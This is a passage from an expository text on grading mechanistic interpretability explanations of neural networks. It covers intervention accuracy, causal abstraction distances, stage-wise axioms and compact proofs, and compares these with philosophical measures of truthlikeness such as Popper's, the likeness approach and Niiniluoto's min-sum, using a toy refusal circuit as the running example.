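Because the method checks each output separately, errors in opposite directions can't cancel. But it checks only outputs, so it can't detect an invented step that doesn't affect them. Suppose a researcher adds the false claim that the network also records whether S is even but never uses the record, and assigns this record to an idle part of the network. Swapping the idle part's activity changes nothing, as predicted, so all of these swaps succeed. If the researcher makes 100 of them and pools the results, the accuracy rises from 92% to 96%.

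A low score can also be misleading, because the hypothesis may be right about the algorithm and wrong about where the network carries it out. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers have to work out which alignments to test, and may miss a real causal structure if they test the wrong ones. But if the alignment maps are allowed to be very flexible, unrelated algorithms can score well.

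### Average error and worst error

Interchange intervention accuracy counts outputs of 11 and 20 equally as failures when the expected output is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines measures that take the size of the error into account. The paper is about causal models in general, with the climate as its main example, but the definitions also apply to neural networks.

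An experimenter can intervene on the network and translate the resulting activity into the algorithm's variables, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. If the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, the two procedures always give the same result. Otherwise, the distance between their results is the error. In the strictest version, the algorithm's distance from the network is the largest error across all permitted interventions and inputs.

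Beckers and colleagues also define an expected distance. It averages over inputs and over the different ways of carrying out the same intervention in the network, but still takes the largest average across the algorithm's interventions. To see the difference in the adding network, suppose the experimenter uses each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits once as the source of S, and all eight failures involve large sums.

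| Value of S copied in | Swaps | Errors in the output | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 90 | none | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 2 | 2, 10 | 6 |
| 18 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Averaged over all 100 swaps, the error is 0.24. But in the algorithm's terms, "set S to 17" is a single intervention, which the experimenter can carry out with 8 and 9 or with 9 and 8. Its average error is 6, so the expected distance is 6. The worst-case distance is 10.

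The overall average hides the explanation's failure on large sums. The worst-case distance reveals a failure but may give too much weight to a very unlikely case. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a room heated to 70°F. In principle, a room with one scorching corner and the rest frozen could average 70°F, but nobody setting a thermostat needs to plan for it. The expected distance gives little weight to such unlikely cases. Beckers and colleagues also define a measure for people who care only about serious errors, based on the probability of an error above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5, this measure is 1/2 in the table, because one of the two swaps that set S to 17 gives an error above 5.

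All of these measures depend on how the researcher defines distance. Beckers and colleagues leave that choice open because different people need different predictions to be accurate.

They also prove a result relevant to attribution graphs and other explanations built on a replacement for the original network. If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of the replacement, and the replacement is always within a distance α of the original, then the algorithm is within kα of the original, where k is the largest factor by which translation into the algorithm's variables can magnify a difference. If k is large, a replacement whose activations closely match the network's can still support a poor explanation.

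### Checking every stage

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) criticises causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy for not directly checking whether an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's. The paper's own method divides the network into stages and requires the explanation to have the same number of stages. For each stage, the researcher supplies one translation from the network's activity into the explanation's symbols and another from the symbols back into activity. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms, each with an error rate of at most ε.

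| Axiom | Test | In the adding network |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Apply one stage of the explanation to the state read from the network, and compare the result with the network's next state | Read x and y from the network, add them, and compare the result with the S read from the network |
| Prefix equivalence | Run the explanation from the start up to that stage, and compare its state with the network's | Compute S from the original input, and compare it with the S read from the network |
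| Component replaceability | Substitute the explanation for one stage of the network, and compare the final outputs | Compute S from the x and y read from the network, translate it into activity, and let the network finish |
| Prefix replaceability | Substitute the explanation for every stage up to that point, and compare the final outputs | Compute S from the original input, translate it into activity, and let the network finish |

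In symbols, prefix equivalence requires that, for every stage i,

Pr[ αᵢ(network's activity after stage i) = explanation's state after stage i ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where αᵢ is the translation into symbols, and the probability is over inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

The two prefix axioms are necessary because small errors accumulate. If each of 20 stages is wrong on 5% of inputs, about 64% of inputs will have at least one error if the errors are independent, and every input will have one in the worst case.

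Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each input is a list of ten clauses such as "a or not b", and the model has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The model got 99.76% of test problems right. According to their explanation, the first layer parses the input into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test whether particular assignments satisfy them. The model answers yes if any of these neurons is strongly active.

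The clauses read from the first layer matched the real ones on every test problem when "a or b" counted as the same clause as "b or a". When the order had to match, the error rate was about 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it doesn't change the logic and has little effect on what the second layer does.

The evaluation compares two descriptions of each of the 34 neurons. The simpler one lists assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them works. The other is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that can also capture assignments that make the neuron less active. The error rates below are upper confidence limits.

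| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the neurons' states | Changes the model's answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at outputs would prefer the lists, even though they got at least one neuron's state wrong on nearly a third of problems. Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy can miss this kind of error.

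These results also depend on the translations. To translate a "true" back into activity, Palumbo and colleagues had to set the neuron's activity well above the threshold they had used to read it. Without this boost, the lists changed the model's answer on 13.5% of problems and the decision trees on 24.9%.

In the second case study by Palumbo and colleagues, the score depended heavily on what counted as a match. The study tested a 2023 explanation by Nanda and colleagues of how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). On their account, the model represents the numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. The axioms compare exact values, so Palumbo and colleagues had to sort these continuous quantities into discrete groups. When they treated two intermediate states as equal if they had identical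 effects later on, the explanation matched perfectly. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for the same stage was 100%. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the looser standard, which removes irrelevant variation, also makes the internal check much less demanding.

The axioms don't measure whether an explanation is understandable, so people have to judge that themselves. A restatement of the network in other symbols could satisfy all four axioms and be just as hard to follow as the network itself. The hypothesis that everything matters remains a problem because none of the methods so far penalizes complexity.

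### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to prove that a model achieves at least a certain accuracy. It grades the explanation on how short the proof is and how high an accuracy it guarantees. The proof has to assume the worst possible behaviour for whatever the explanation leaves out. A proof can always avoid this assumption by running the model on every input, but it is then extremely long.

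Each of 151 small transformers was trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to into the output.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The longest proof checks them all. A much shorter one separates the model into three paths: one determines where the head attends, one determines what it copies, and one bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues proved that it is then enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Still shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. In all, they tried 102 proof strategies, including these four:

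| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Separate the three paths | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without using the fact that some terms barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The third strategy guarantees only 70.2% because its explanation simplifies the model, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation ignores. The last two rows show that using an extra piece of understanding doubles the guarantee at about the same length.

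More accurate explanations also led to better guarantees. Some strategies assume that the attention pattern depends on size alone, which is closer to the truth for some of the 151 models than for others. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, guarantees were higher for models that fit this assumption better. The relationship was loose and explained only 41% of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

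With this method, the hypothesis that everything matters no longer gets a perfect score automatically. It corresponds to checking every input, which gives the best guarantee but the longest proof. A false explanation cannot produce a guarantee higher than the model's real accuracy, because the proof has to be valid.

A proof of accuracy tests only the claims it uses. If an explanation includes an invented step that the proof doesn't use, that step affects neither the proof's length nor its guarantee. The method also requires a formal definition of good performance. This is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition for recognizing a dangerous request.

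The main obstacle to scaling is that small unexplained errors accumulate under worst-case assumptions. Suppose ten stages of a network each add noise that can move the output by 1 in either direction, and the model gives the right answer unless the total exceeds 5. If the noise is random and independent, the total is usually around 3, and the model is mostly right. But a proof that can't rule out all ten errors pointing the same way has to allow for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee a right answer. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their one-layer models. When they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs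 with arguments about what typically happens.

Compact proofs can therefore underrate a good explanation of a large model. The explanation might describe every important mechanism correctly and still guarantee nothing, because of noise that rarely affects the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes two later studies in the same line of work but still describes scaling to much larger models as an open problem.

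### Several grades instead of one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers need a broader set of criteria. They cite two groups that studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of what appeared to be the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

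Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the observations it was built to explain, while fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new ones. Simplicity can mean a small number of parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features. Judging the autoencoders' explanations by description length instead of the number of active features helped prevent features from splitting into ever narrower ones.

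They also value an explanation that accounts for several observations together. They call this co-explanation and define it as

ln( P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ),

where E is the explanation. Suppose an experimenter ablates head 1 in the refusal model, and refusals become rarer in both English and French. One explanation has a single mechanism for both languages. It gives a probability of 1/2 to a fall in both and 1/2 to a fall in neither. Another has two independent mechanisms and gives a probability of 1/2 to a fall in each language. Both explanations predict each result equally well on its own. But the first gives the combined result a probability of 1/2, and the second gives it only 1/4. The first therefore has a co-explanation of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the second has none.

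Another virtue of an explanation is being hard to vary, which counts against explanations that people can easily patch to fit inconvenient results. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would increase its score, defined as log accuracy minus complexity. Adding a special exception for one odd prompt increases the score only if it raises log accuracy by more than it raises complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the framework to assess four approaches: clustering inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders, circuits and compact proofs. They consider compact proofs promising because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. They rate circuit research well for its testable causal claims but poorly on co-explanation, since researchers usually study each circuit separately, and they note that it offers few general laws about which circuits to expect. These ratings are their judgments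 of how much weight each approach gives to each virtue, so they don't show that one approach produces truer explanations than another.

It is also debatable whether every virtue of an explanation is a sign that it is true. Simplicity is the most doubtful sign for neural networks, because training rewards good predictions whether or not people can describe the mechanism briefly. A simple explanation may be easier to use without being closer to what the network does.

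Keeping the grades separate at least makes such conflicts visible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations for which no rival is both simpler and more accurate. This rules out some candidates but often leaves several. In the 2-SAT model, the lists of assignments are simpler and preserve the output better, while the decision trees are more accurate about the neurons. Someone monitoring those neurons therefore has reason to choose the trees, and someone who only needs to predict the model's answers, the lists.

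## Which measures of closeness to the truth have philosophers proposed, and where do they fail?

Philosophers have tried to combine accuracy and informativeness in a single measure of closeness to the truth. Some measures compare what follows logically from a claim, and others compare the possible states of affairs that the claim leaves open.

We can test a measure on the three claims about the refusal model. All three are true, so the target is "A, B and C". A sensible measure should rank "A and B" above "A", because both are true and "A and B" is more informative. It should also rank "A, B and not C", which contains one mistake, above "not A, not B and not C", which is entirely wrong. Most people would expect the entirely wrong description to rank below saying nothing, represented by the empty statement "A or not A".

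### Popper's definition

Popper proposed his definition in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). It uses the consequences of a theory, which are all the statements that follow from it logically. Write T(X) for the true consequences of an explanation X, and F(X) for its false ones. X is at least as close to the truth as Y if

T(X) ⊇ T(Y) and F(X) ⊆ F(Y).

In words, X has every true consequence that Y has, and no false consequence that Y lacks. X is closer than Y if, in addition, X has a true consequence that Y lacks or Y has a false consequence that X lacks.

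The definition works well for true explanations. If A and B are both true, "A and B" is closer to the truth than "A" because it has all the consequences of "A" and more, and none of them is false. Among true explanations, the target itself ranks closest and an explanation that makes no claims ranks furthest away.

Counting consequences helps with false explanations. A statement in this vocabulary is either true or false in each of the eight rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 statements, counting logically equivalent ones as the same. A statement follows from an explanation if it is true in every row the explanation leaves open, so an explanation that leaves k rows open has 2^(8−k) consequences.

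| Explanation | Rows left open | True consequences | False consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the target) | 1 | 128 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 64 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Silence | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and not C | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Not A | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Not A and not B | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Not A, not B and not C | 1 | 64 | 64 |

Every false explanation has exactly as many true consequences as false ones. If a false statement S follows from the explanation, then so does "S, or else A, B and C", which is true. This pairs each false consequence with a different true one and leaves no true consequence unpaired. The explanation with one mistake and the wholly wrong story therefore have the same totals.

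Popper's definition compares the sets themselves, not just their sizes, but in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under it no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give a two-step proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let X and Y both be false, and let f be any false consequence of X.

1. Suppose X has a true consequence a that Y lacks. Then "a and f" follows from X, and it is false because f is. It can't follow from Y, because a would then follow from Y too. So X also has a false consequence that Y lacks.
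2. Suppose Y has a false consequence g that X lacks. Then "if f, then g" follows from Y, because g does, and it is true, because f is false. It can't follow from X, because X already implies f and would then imply g. So Y also has a true consequence that X lacks.

X can never be closer to the truth than Y, because any true consequences it adds bring extra false ones, and it can avoid Y's false consequences only by losing some true ones.

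In the refusal model, let X be "A, B and not C" and let Y be the wholly wrong story. X implies the true statement A, and Y does not. But X also implies "A and not C", which is false and doesn't follow from Y. Y implies the false statement "not A", and X does not. But Y also implies "if not C, then not A", which is true because C is true, and X does not imply it. Nobody would credit the wholly wrong story for that conditional, yet it is enough to stop X from counting as closer.

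The definition also never ranks a false theory above a true one, because a true theory has no false consequences. An explanation with 99 correct claims and one mistake therefore could not be closer to the truth than an explanation that makes no claims. Popper wanted to describe science as progressing through a series of false theories, each closer to the truth than the one before, and his definition rules that out.

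### Truth content alone

One response, which tempted Popper, is to compare only true consequences. X is then closer to the truth than Y if T(X) contains all of T(Y) and more.

This makes it possible to rank some false theories, but the ranking is wrong. If one false theory implies another, it always ranks as closer to the truth. "Not C" has 8 true consequences. Adding the mistake "not B" raises the number to 32, and adding "not A" as well raises it to 64. Each addition keeps all the earlier true consequences, so each new mistake counts as progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes there are nine planets and, by this measure, improves the theory by adding that they are all made of green cheese. Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because anyone who knows that a theory is false could improve it by adding any claim at all.

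Miller and the Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers developed a version that compares rows instead of consequences. The distance is the number of rows that the explanation leaves open but the target doesn't, plus the number that the target leaves open but the explanation doesn't. "A and B" is at distance 1 from the target because it leaves open one row too many. "Not A" is at distance 5 because it leaves open four wrong rows and excludes the right one. But "not A and not B" is at distance 3 and the wholly wrong story is at distance 2, so adding mistakes can still reduce the distance. "A, B and not C" is also at distance 2.

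These measures fail because they depend only on whether an explanation is true and how much it rules out. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false and about equally specific, so these measures must give them about the same score.

### Counting only relevant consequences

Another way to repair Popper's definition is to count only some of a theory's consequences. The Tichý-Miller proof depends on artificial consequences, such as "a and f" and "if f, then g", which repeat or dilute information the measure has already counted.

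Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner count a consequence as relevant only if it is equivalent to an atomic claim, the negation of one, or several of these joined by "or", so conjunctions such as "A and not C" no longer count separately. If A and B are true, their method ranks "A and not B" as closer to the truth than "not B", and "not B" as closer than "not A and not B". This answers the child's play objection, because a correct addition to a false explanation improves it and a wrong addition makes it worse.

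A simpler rule counts only atomic claims and their negations. Cevolani and Festa (2018) describe a measure of this kind in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*. It takes the number of true such claims that follow from an explanation, subtracts the number of false ones, and divides by the number of atomic claims in the vocabulary. The target scores 1, "A and B" scores 2/3, and the wholly wrong story scores −1. "A, B and not C" scores 1/3, the same as "A" alone, and an explanation that makes no claims scores 0.

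This works for explanations that are lists of claims. It fails for an explanation such as "at least one of A and B", from which no atomic claim follows. That explanation is true and rules out two of the eight rows, but it scores 0, the same as saying nothing. "At least one of the three claims is wrong" also scores 0, although it is false and rules out only the target. This limitation matters because researchers do make either-or claims about networks, for example when they suspect that a backup head can take over from the main one.

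Cevolani and Festa solve the problem by also counting partial support. They treat the rows that an explanation X leaves open as equally likely, and let m(b|X) be the proportion of those rows in which a true atomic claim b holds. Each b contributes 2 · (m(b|X) − 1/2), which is 1 if X implies b, 0 if X has no bearing on b, and −1 if X implies that b is false. The score is the average of these contributions.

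"At least one of A and B is true" leaves six rows open. A holds in four of them, so it contributes 2 · (4/6 − 1/2) = 1/3. B also contributes 1/3, and C contributes nothing. The score is (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 0.22, a little better than the 0 for saying nothing. "At least one of the three claims is wrong" scores −0.14.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties for approaches based on relevant consequences. These approaches work in small vocabularies like this one, but philosophers still need to extend them to richer languages with terms such as "every" and "some". Schurz and Weingartner's original method also shares Popper's problem that no false claim can be closer to the truth than a true one. They later removed this problem by adding up a weight for each relevant consequence, which assumes that there are finitely many consequences. Any test of relevance also depends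 on which claims are atomic in the vocabulary.

*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (Romero, 2026) uses a fixed list of elementary claims for a more limited purpose. It gives each claim a value between 0 and 1, which for a numerical claim depends on how far the number is from the measured one. It then averages these values, weighting each claim by its relevance to the problem. If A, B and C are all true, "A, B and not C" scores 2/3 with equal weights, and 1/2 if C is as important as A and B together.

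Romero averages over the full list because an older rule, which combined two claims at a time, gave different scores depending on the placement of brackets. Under that rule, "(A and B) and not C" scores 1/2, while "A and (B and not C)" scores 3/4, although they mean the same thing.

Romero distinguishes this kind of partial truth from closeness to the complete truth. The average covers only the claims that an explanation makes, so "A" alone scores 100%, the same as the target. Romero also acknowledges that accurate claims can offset an important error. With equal weights, adding nine true details to "A, B and not C" raises its score from 67% to 92%, but an engineer who relied on it would still believe that no answer can get past the danger signal.

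### Measuring distances between possible states

The likeness approach, which Tichý and Risto Hilpinen developed independently in the 1970s, compares possible states of affairs, here the eight rows, by how closely they resemble the target. Tichý suggested counting the atomic claims on which a row differs from the target. The row "A, B and not C" is then at distance 1, and the wholly wrong row is at distance 3. This produces the ranking that Popper's definition could not.

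An explanation usually leaves several rows open, so a likeness measure also needs a rule for combining their distances into one for the explanation. Philosophers call this the extension problem. Schurz and Weingartner regard it as the main weakness of the approach, because many rules are possible and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

Hilpinen's rule compares explanations by the distances of their closest and farthest rows. The closest row's distance indicates how near the explanation is to being true, and is zero for every true explanation. The farthest row's distance is a rough guide to how informative the explanation is, since a vague explanation leaves distant possibilities open. One explanation is closer to the truth than another if neither distance is greater and at least one is smaller. "A and B" therefore ranks above "A", and silence ranks above the wholly wrong story.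 But the rule still never ranks a false explanation above a true one. For example, "A, B and not C" can't rank above silence, because its closest row is at distance 1 and silence has a closest row at distance 0.

Averaging the closest and farthest distances removes this restriction, but it ignores every row in between. Consider two true explanations:

- "At most one of the three claims is wrong, or all of them are."
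- "None of the three claims is wrong, or at least two of them are."

Both leave the target and the wholly wrong row open, so both score (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. But the other three rows are at distance 1 in one case and distance 2 in the other, so the scores ought to differ.

Tichý and Graham Oddie average the distances of all the rows an explanation leaves open. This gives 1.2 and 1.8 for the two explanations above. "A and B" leaves open rows at distances 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. "A" leaves open rows at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its average is 1.0.

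| Explanation | Closest row | Farthest row | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| A, B and not C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Silence | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Not A | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Not A and not B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Not A, not B and not C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an equivalent example about the weather but prints 1.3 for "A" and 1.7 for "not A", where this table has 1.0 and 2.0. Its own totals for these cases are 4 and 8, each over four rows, so the averages should be 1.0 and 2.0.

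When an explanation is a list of claims, each wrong claim adds 1 to the average distance and each missing claim adds 0.5, because a missing claim is wrong in half of the rows left open. "A" leaves out two claims and "A, B and not C" gets one wrong, so they tie at 1. This tie is debatable, because someone who wants to know whether an answer can get past the danger signal is better off with "A", which leaves the question open instead of answering it wrongly.

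The average is equivalent to Cevolani and Festa's measure, even though they started from consequences. They proved that their score is always twice the average closeness minus 1, where closeness is the proportion of atomic claims that a row gets right. In the refusal model, the score is 1 − 2d/3, where d is the average distance, so an average distance of 1.0 gives a score of 1/3 and 3.0 gives −1. The agreement between two such different approaches is some reason to take the measure seriously, although both depend on the same choice of atomic claims and treat the rows as equally important.

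### When a stronger truth scores worse

The average sometimes ranks a more informative truth below a less informative one. For example, "A or not B" means that if head 2 turns the danger signal into a refusal, then head 1 produced the signal. This is true, and it rules out two rows, at distances 1 and 2. The remaining six rows have an average distance of 9/6 = 1.5, the same as saying nothing, so the explanation gets no credit. The weaker claim "A or not B or C" has a better average of 10/7, or about 1.43.

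A true explanation can even score worse than saying nothing. The statement "None of the three claims is wrong, or at least two of them are" rules out the three rows with exactly one mistake, which raises the average distance to 1.8, compared with 1.5 for saying nothing.

Popper would have considered this unacceptable, since he held that the more informative of two truths is always closer to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against that principle using the number of planets. It starts with the true statement "there are 8, or between 10 and 20" and narrows it step by step to "there are 8, or exactly 20". Each statement is true and more informative than the last, but the alternatives to 8 become steadily worse. False statements such as "between 10 and 20" and "between 11 and 20" clearly move away from the truth as they narrow to 20. It would be odd if adding "there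 are 8, or" to each of them reversed the trend.

This argument makes Popper's principle less compelling, but it doesn't show that averaging is right. The average distance of the true statements rises from 6.4 to 8.4 as the range narrows, but falls to 6.0 for "8 or exactly 20", because the correct answer is one of only two possibilities. Averaging matches the intuition for most of the sequence but not at the end.

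The problem matters less for explanations that are lists of claims. Cevolani and Festa proved that adding another true claim to a list of true claims always reduces the average distance. The anomalies arise with conditionals and either-or claims.

### Niiniluoto's min-sum measure

Ilkka Niiniluoto designed the min-sum likeness measure to always rank the more informative of two truths as closer. It combines the closest row's distance from the truth with the sum of the distances of all the rows the statement leaves open. Ruling out a wrong row always reduces that sum, so the stronger truth scores better.

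The simplest version averages the two numbers, but it ranks the wholly wrong story above silence. The wholly wrong story has one row, at distance 3, so it scores (3 + 3)/2 = 3. Silence has a closest row at distance 0, but the distances of all eight rows add up to 12, so it scores (0 + 12)/2 = 6. The sum grows with the number of rows and outweighs the distance of the closest row.

Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, gives Niiniluoto's full formula, which puts both terms on a scale from 0 to 1:

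distance = γ · (closest distance / 3) + γ′ · (sum of distances / 12),

where 3 and 12 are the largest possible values in the refusal model, and γ and γ′ are weights. With both weights at 1/2, silence scores 0.5 and the wholly wrong story scores 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so silence is now closer.

| Explanation | Sum of distances | Min-sum, not normalised | Min-sum, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
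| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.167 |
| A, B and not C | 1 | 1 | 0.208 |
| Silence | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Not A | 8 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Not A and not B | 5 | 3.5 | 0.542 |
| Not A, not B and not C | 3 | 3 | 0.625 |

Normalising also reverses the order of "A" and "A, B and not C", which the average ranks equally. The result also depends on the weights, and nothing in the formula determines which weights are right. If γ is 0.4 and γ′ is 0.6, the wholly wrong story scores 0.55 and silence scores 0.6, so the absurd ranking returns.

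Min-sum also penalises uncertainty between equally good alternatives. Suppose a researcher knows that A is true and wrongly believes that exactly one of B and C is false, without knowing which. This leaves two rows open, each at distance 1 from the truth. Normalised min-sum gives the explanation 0.25, which is worse than the 0.208 it gives either row alone. Niiniluoto regards this as correct because the explanation is less informative than a definite choice. The average measure puts the explanation and both rows at distance 1.

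Kuipers reports how the measures perform on 13 conditions that Niiniluoto proposed for any measure of truthlikeness. Niiniluoto's own measure, min-sum, unsurprisingly does best. It meets all 13, though some only for certain weights. The average fails the conditions that stronger truths should be closer and that a definite choice should beat two equally distant alternatives. It only partly meets a condition about adding a row to an explanation.

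Kuipers objects that min-sum adds two different kinds of quantity, a distance and a ratio of sums. As a result, an explanation that leaves only one row open doesn't get that row's distance as its score. "A, B and not C" differs from the target on one of three claims, a distance of 0.333, but its score is 0.208.

Kuipers prefers to multiply closeness by a factor for size. One of his measures divides the closeness of the nearest row by the number of rows left open. Silence then scores 1/8 and the wholly wrong story scores 0, which is reasonable. But "A and B" scores 1/2, while "A, B and not C" scores 2/3. A researcher who correctly describes heads 1 and 2 could therefore improve the explanation's score by adding the false claim that no answer can get past them, because the gain from being specific outweighs the loss from the error. This is a milder form of child's play.

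### Why the approaches are hard to combine

Zwart and Franssen (2007) argued in *An impossibility theorem for verisimilitude* that no measure can really compromise between the likeness approach, which respects likeness between rows, and the content approach, which ranks every stronger truth as closer. They adapted Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating the two approaches like voters whose rankings must be merged. Any rule that meets their conditions in effect follows only one of the approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* objects that they defined both approaches too narrowly, excluding Popper's own proposal from the content approach and Tichý's average from the likeness approach.

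Oddie (2013), in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, used broader definitions and found that the approaches are compatible, but only at the cost of bringing back Popper's problem. Oddie started from three principles for extending distances from rows to explanations:

- **Uniform distance:** if all the rows left open are equally far from the target, the explanation is at that distance too.
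- **Pareto:** replacing a row with one that is at least as close can't make the explanation worse.
- **Difference:** the effect of such a replacement depends at most on the distances of the two rows and the number of rows left open.

Averaging is the only rule that satisfies all three conditions, apart from versions that give some rows more weight than others. The example of the researcher who can't choose between B and C shows that min-sum violates uniform distance.

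If an averaging measure must also rank every stronger truth as closer, then no falsehood can be closer to the truth than any true statement, even an empty one. Silence leaves every row open. Ruling out one false row gives a stronger truth, so the average distance must fall. Removing a row lowers an average only if the row was above it, so every false row must be farther from the target than the average for silence. A false explanation leaves only false rows open, so its average is also worse than that of silence, while every true statement is at least as close as silence.

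The refusal model doesn't meet this extra requirement. The row "A, B and not C" is at distance 1, less than the average of 1.5 for no explanation, and ruling it out raises the average to 11/7, or about 1.57. To meet the requirement, someone would have to increase that row's distance until the explanation with one mistake ranked worse than no explanation.

In the extreme case, all false rows are at distance 1 from the target. A true explanation that leaves k rows open then has an average distance of (k − 1)/k, and every false explanation has a distance of 1, so again no falsehood is closer than any other. These distances agree with Popper's ranking wherever his definition gives one.

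So anyone who wants some false explanations to count as closer to the truth than saying nothing must reject either one of Oddie's principles or the rule that stronger truths are always closer. The Encyclopedia describes uniform distance and Pareto as compelling, so the choice is between rejecting the difference principle and rejecting the rule about stronger truths. For mechanistic explanations, rejecting the rule about stronger truths seems better, since it still holds for lists of true claims. Giving up on ranking false explanations would be much worse, because almost every detailed account of a large model contains some mistakes.

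These measures all grade combinations of separate claims. Philosophers have other measures for functions, probabilities and causal claims. The distances between rows depend on which claims we treat as atomic, and Miller's main objection to the likeness approach is based on this.

### How interpretability scores compare

Some interpretability scores have the same weaknesses as these measures. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a hypothesis as a blacklist of interventions, where any swap not on the list is allowed. The hypothesis that everything matters blacklists every swap, so no result can count against it and it gets a perfect score.

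In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis that rules nothing out behaves like a tautology, a statement such as "A or not A" that is true whatever the facts are. The average measure places a tautology at a distance of 1.5, halfway between the target and the wholly wrong story, but causal scrubbing gives such a hypothesis the same score as the truth. In this respect, causal scrubbing resembles the part of Hilpinen's rule that uses only the closest row, which gives every true statement a perfect score no matter how little it rules out. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific hypotheses when other things are equal, but they deliberately left specificity out of the score.

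Whether a hypothesis that reproduces the whole network is like a tautology depends on the vocabulary. It is a complete description in terms of weights and activations, but it leaves all three claims about refusal open, so it is uninformative for someone who wants to know which are true.

Precision, another of the virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose, is one way to measure what causal scrubbing leaves out. It is the average log-probability that an explanation would assign to the observations if the explanation were true. If an explanation assigns a probability of 0.9 to a fall in refusals after an experimenter ablates head 1, its precision is 0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 = −0.33. An explanation that assigns a probability of 0.5 has a precision of −0.69. Precision doesn't depend on what happens in the experiment, so a confident mistake gets as much credit as a confident success. Researchers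 therefore have to combine it with accuracy and decide how much weight to give each, as Niiniluoto did with his two terms.

Interpretability researchers could repeat Popper's mistake of counting every consequence. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends treating the method as a way to compute a prediction that a hypothesis makes. If researchers derived every statement that follows from an explanation and reported the proportion that are correct, all false explanations of the refusal model would score exactly 50%, whether they contained one mistake or were wholly wrong.

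A badly chosen set of predictions causes similar trouble, even though no experimenter tests every logical consequence. The false claim about an idle part of the adding network raised interchange intervention accuracy because its predictions were correct but irrelevant to whether the claim was true. A score needs a rule for which predictions count, just as Schurz and Weingartner needed a rule for relevant consequences. Palumbo and colleagues' axioms partly provide such a rule by checking each stage of an explanation separately, much as the simpler consequence measures check each atomic claim.

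Circuit faithfulness has a different problem, because it treats omissions as denials. The average measure puts "A and B", which leaves C open, at a distance of 0.5 from the truth, and "A, B and not C", which denies that there is a second path, at 1.0. But when an experimenter runs a circuit made of heads 1 and 2, ablation disables the second path, so a researcher who hasn't studied that path gets the same score as one who believes it doesn't exist.

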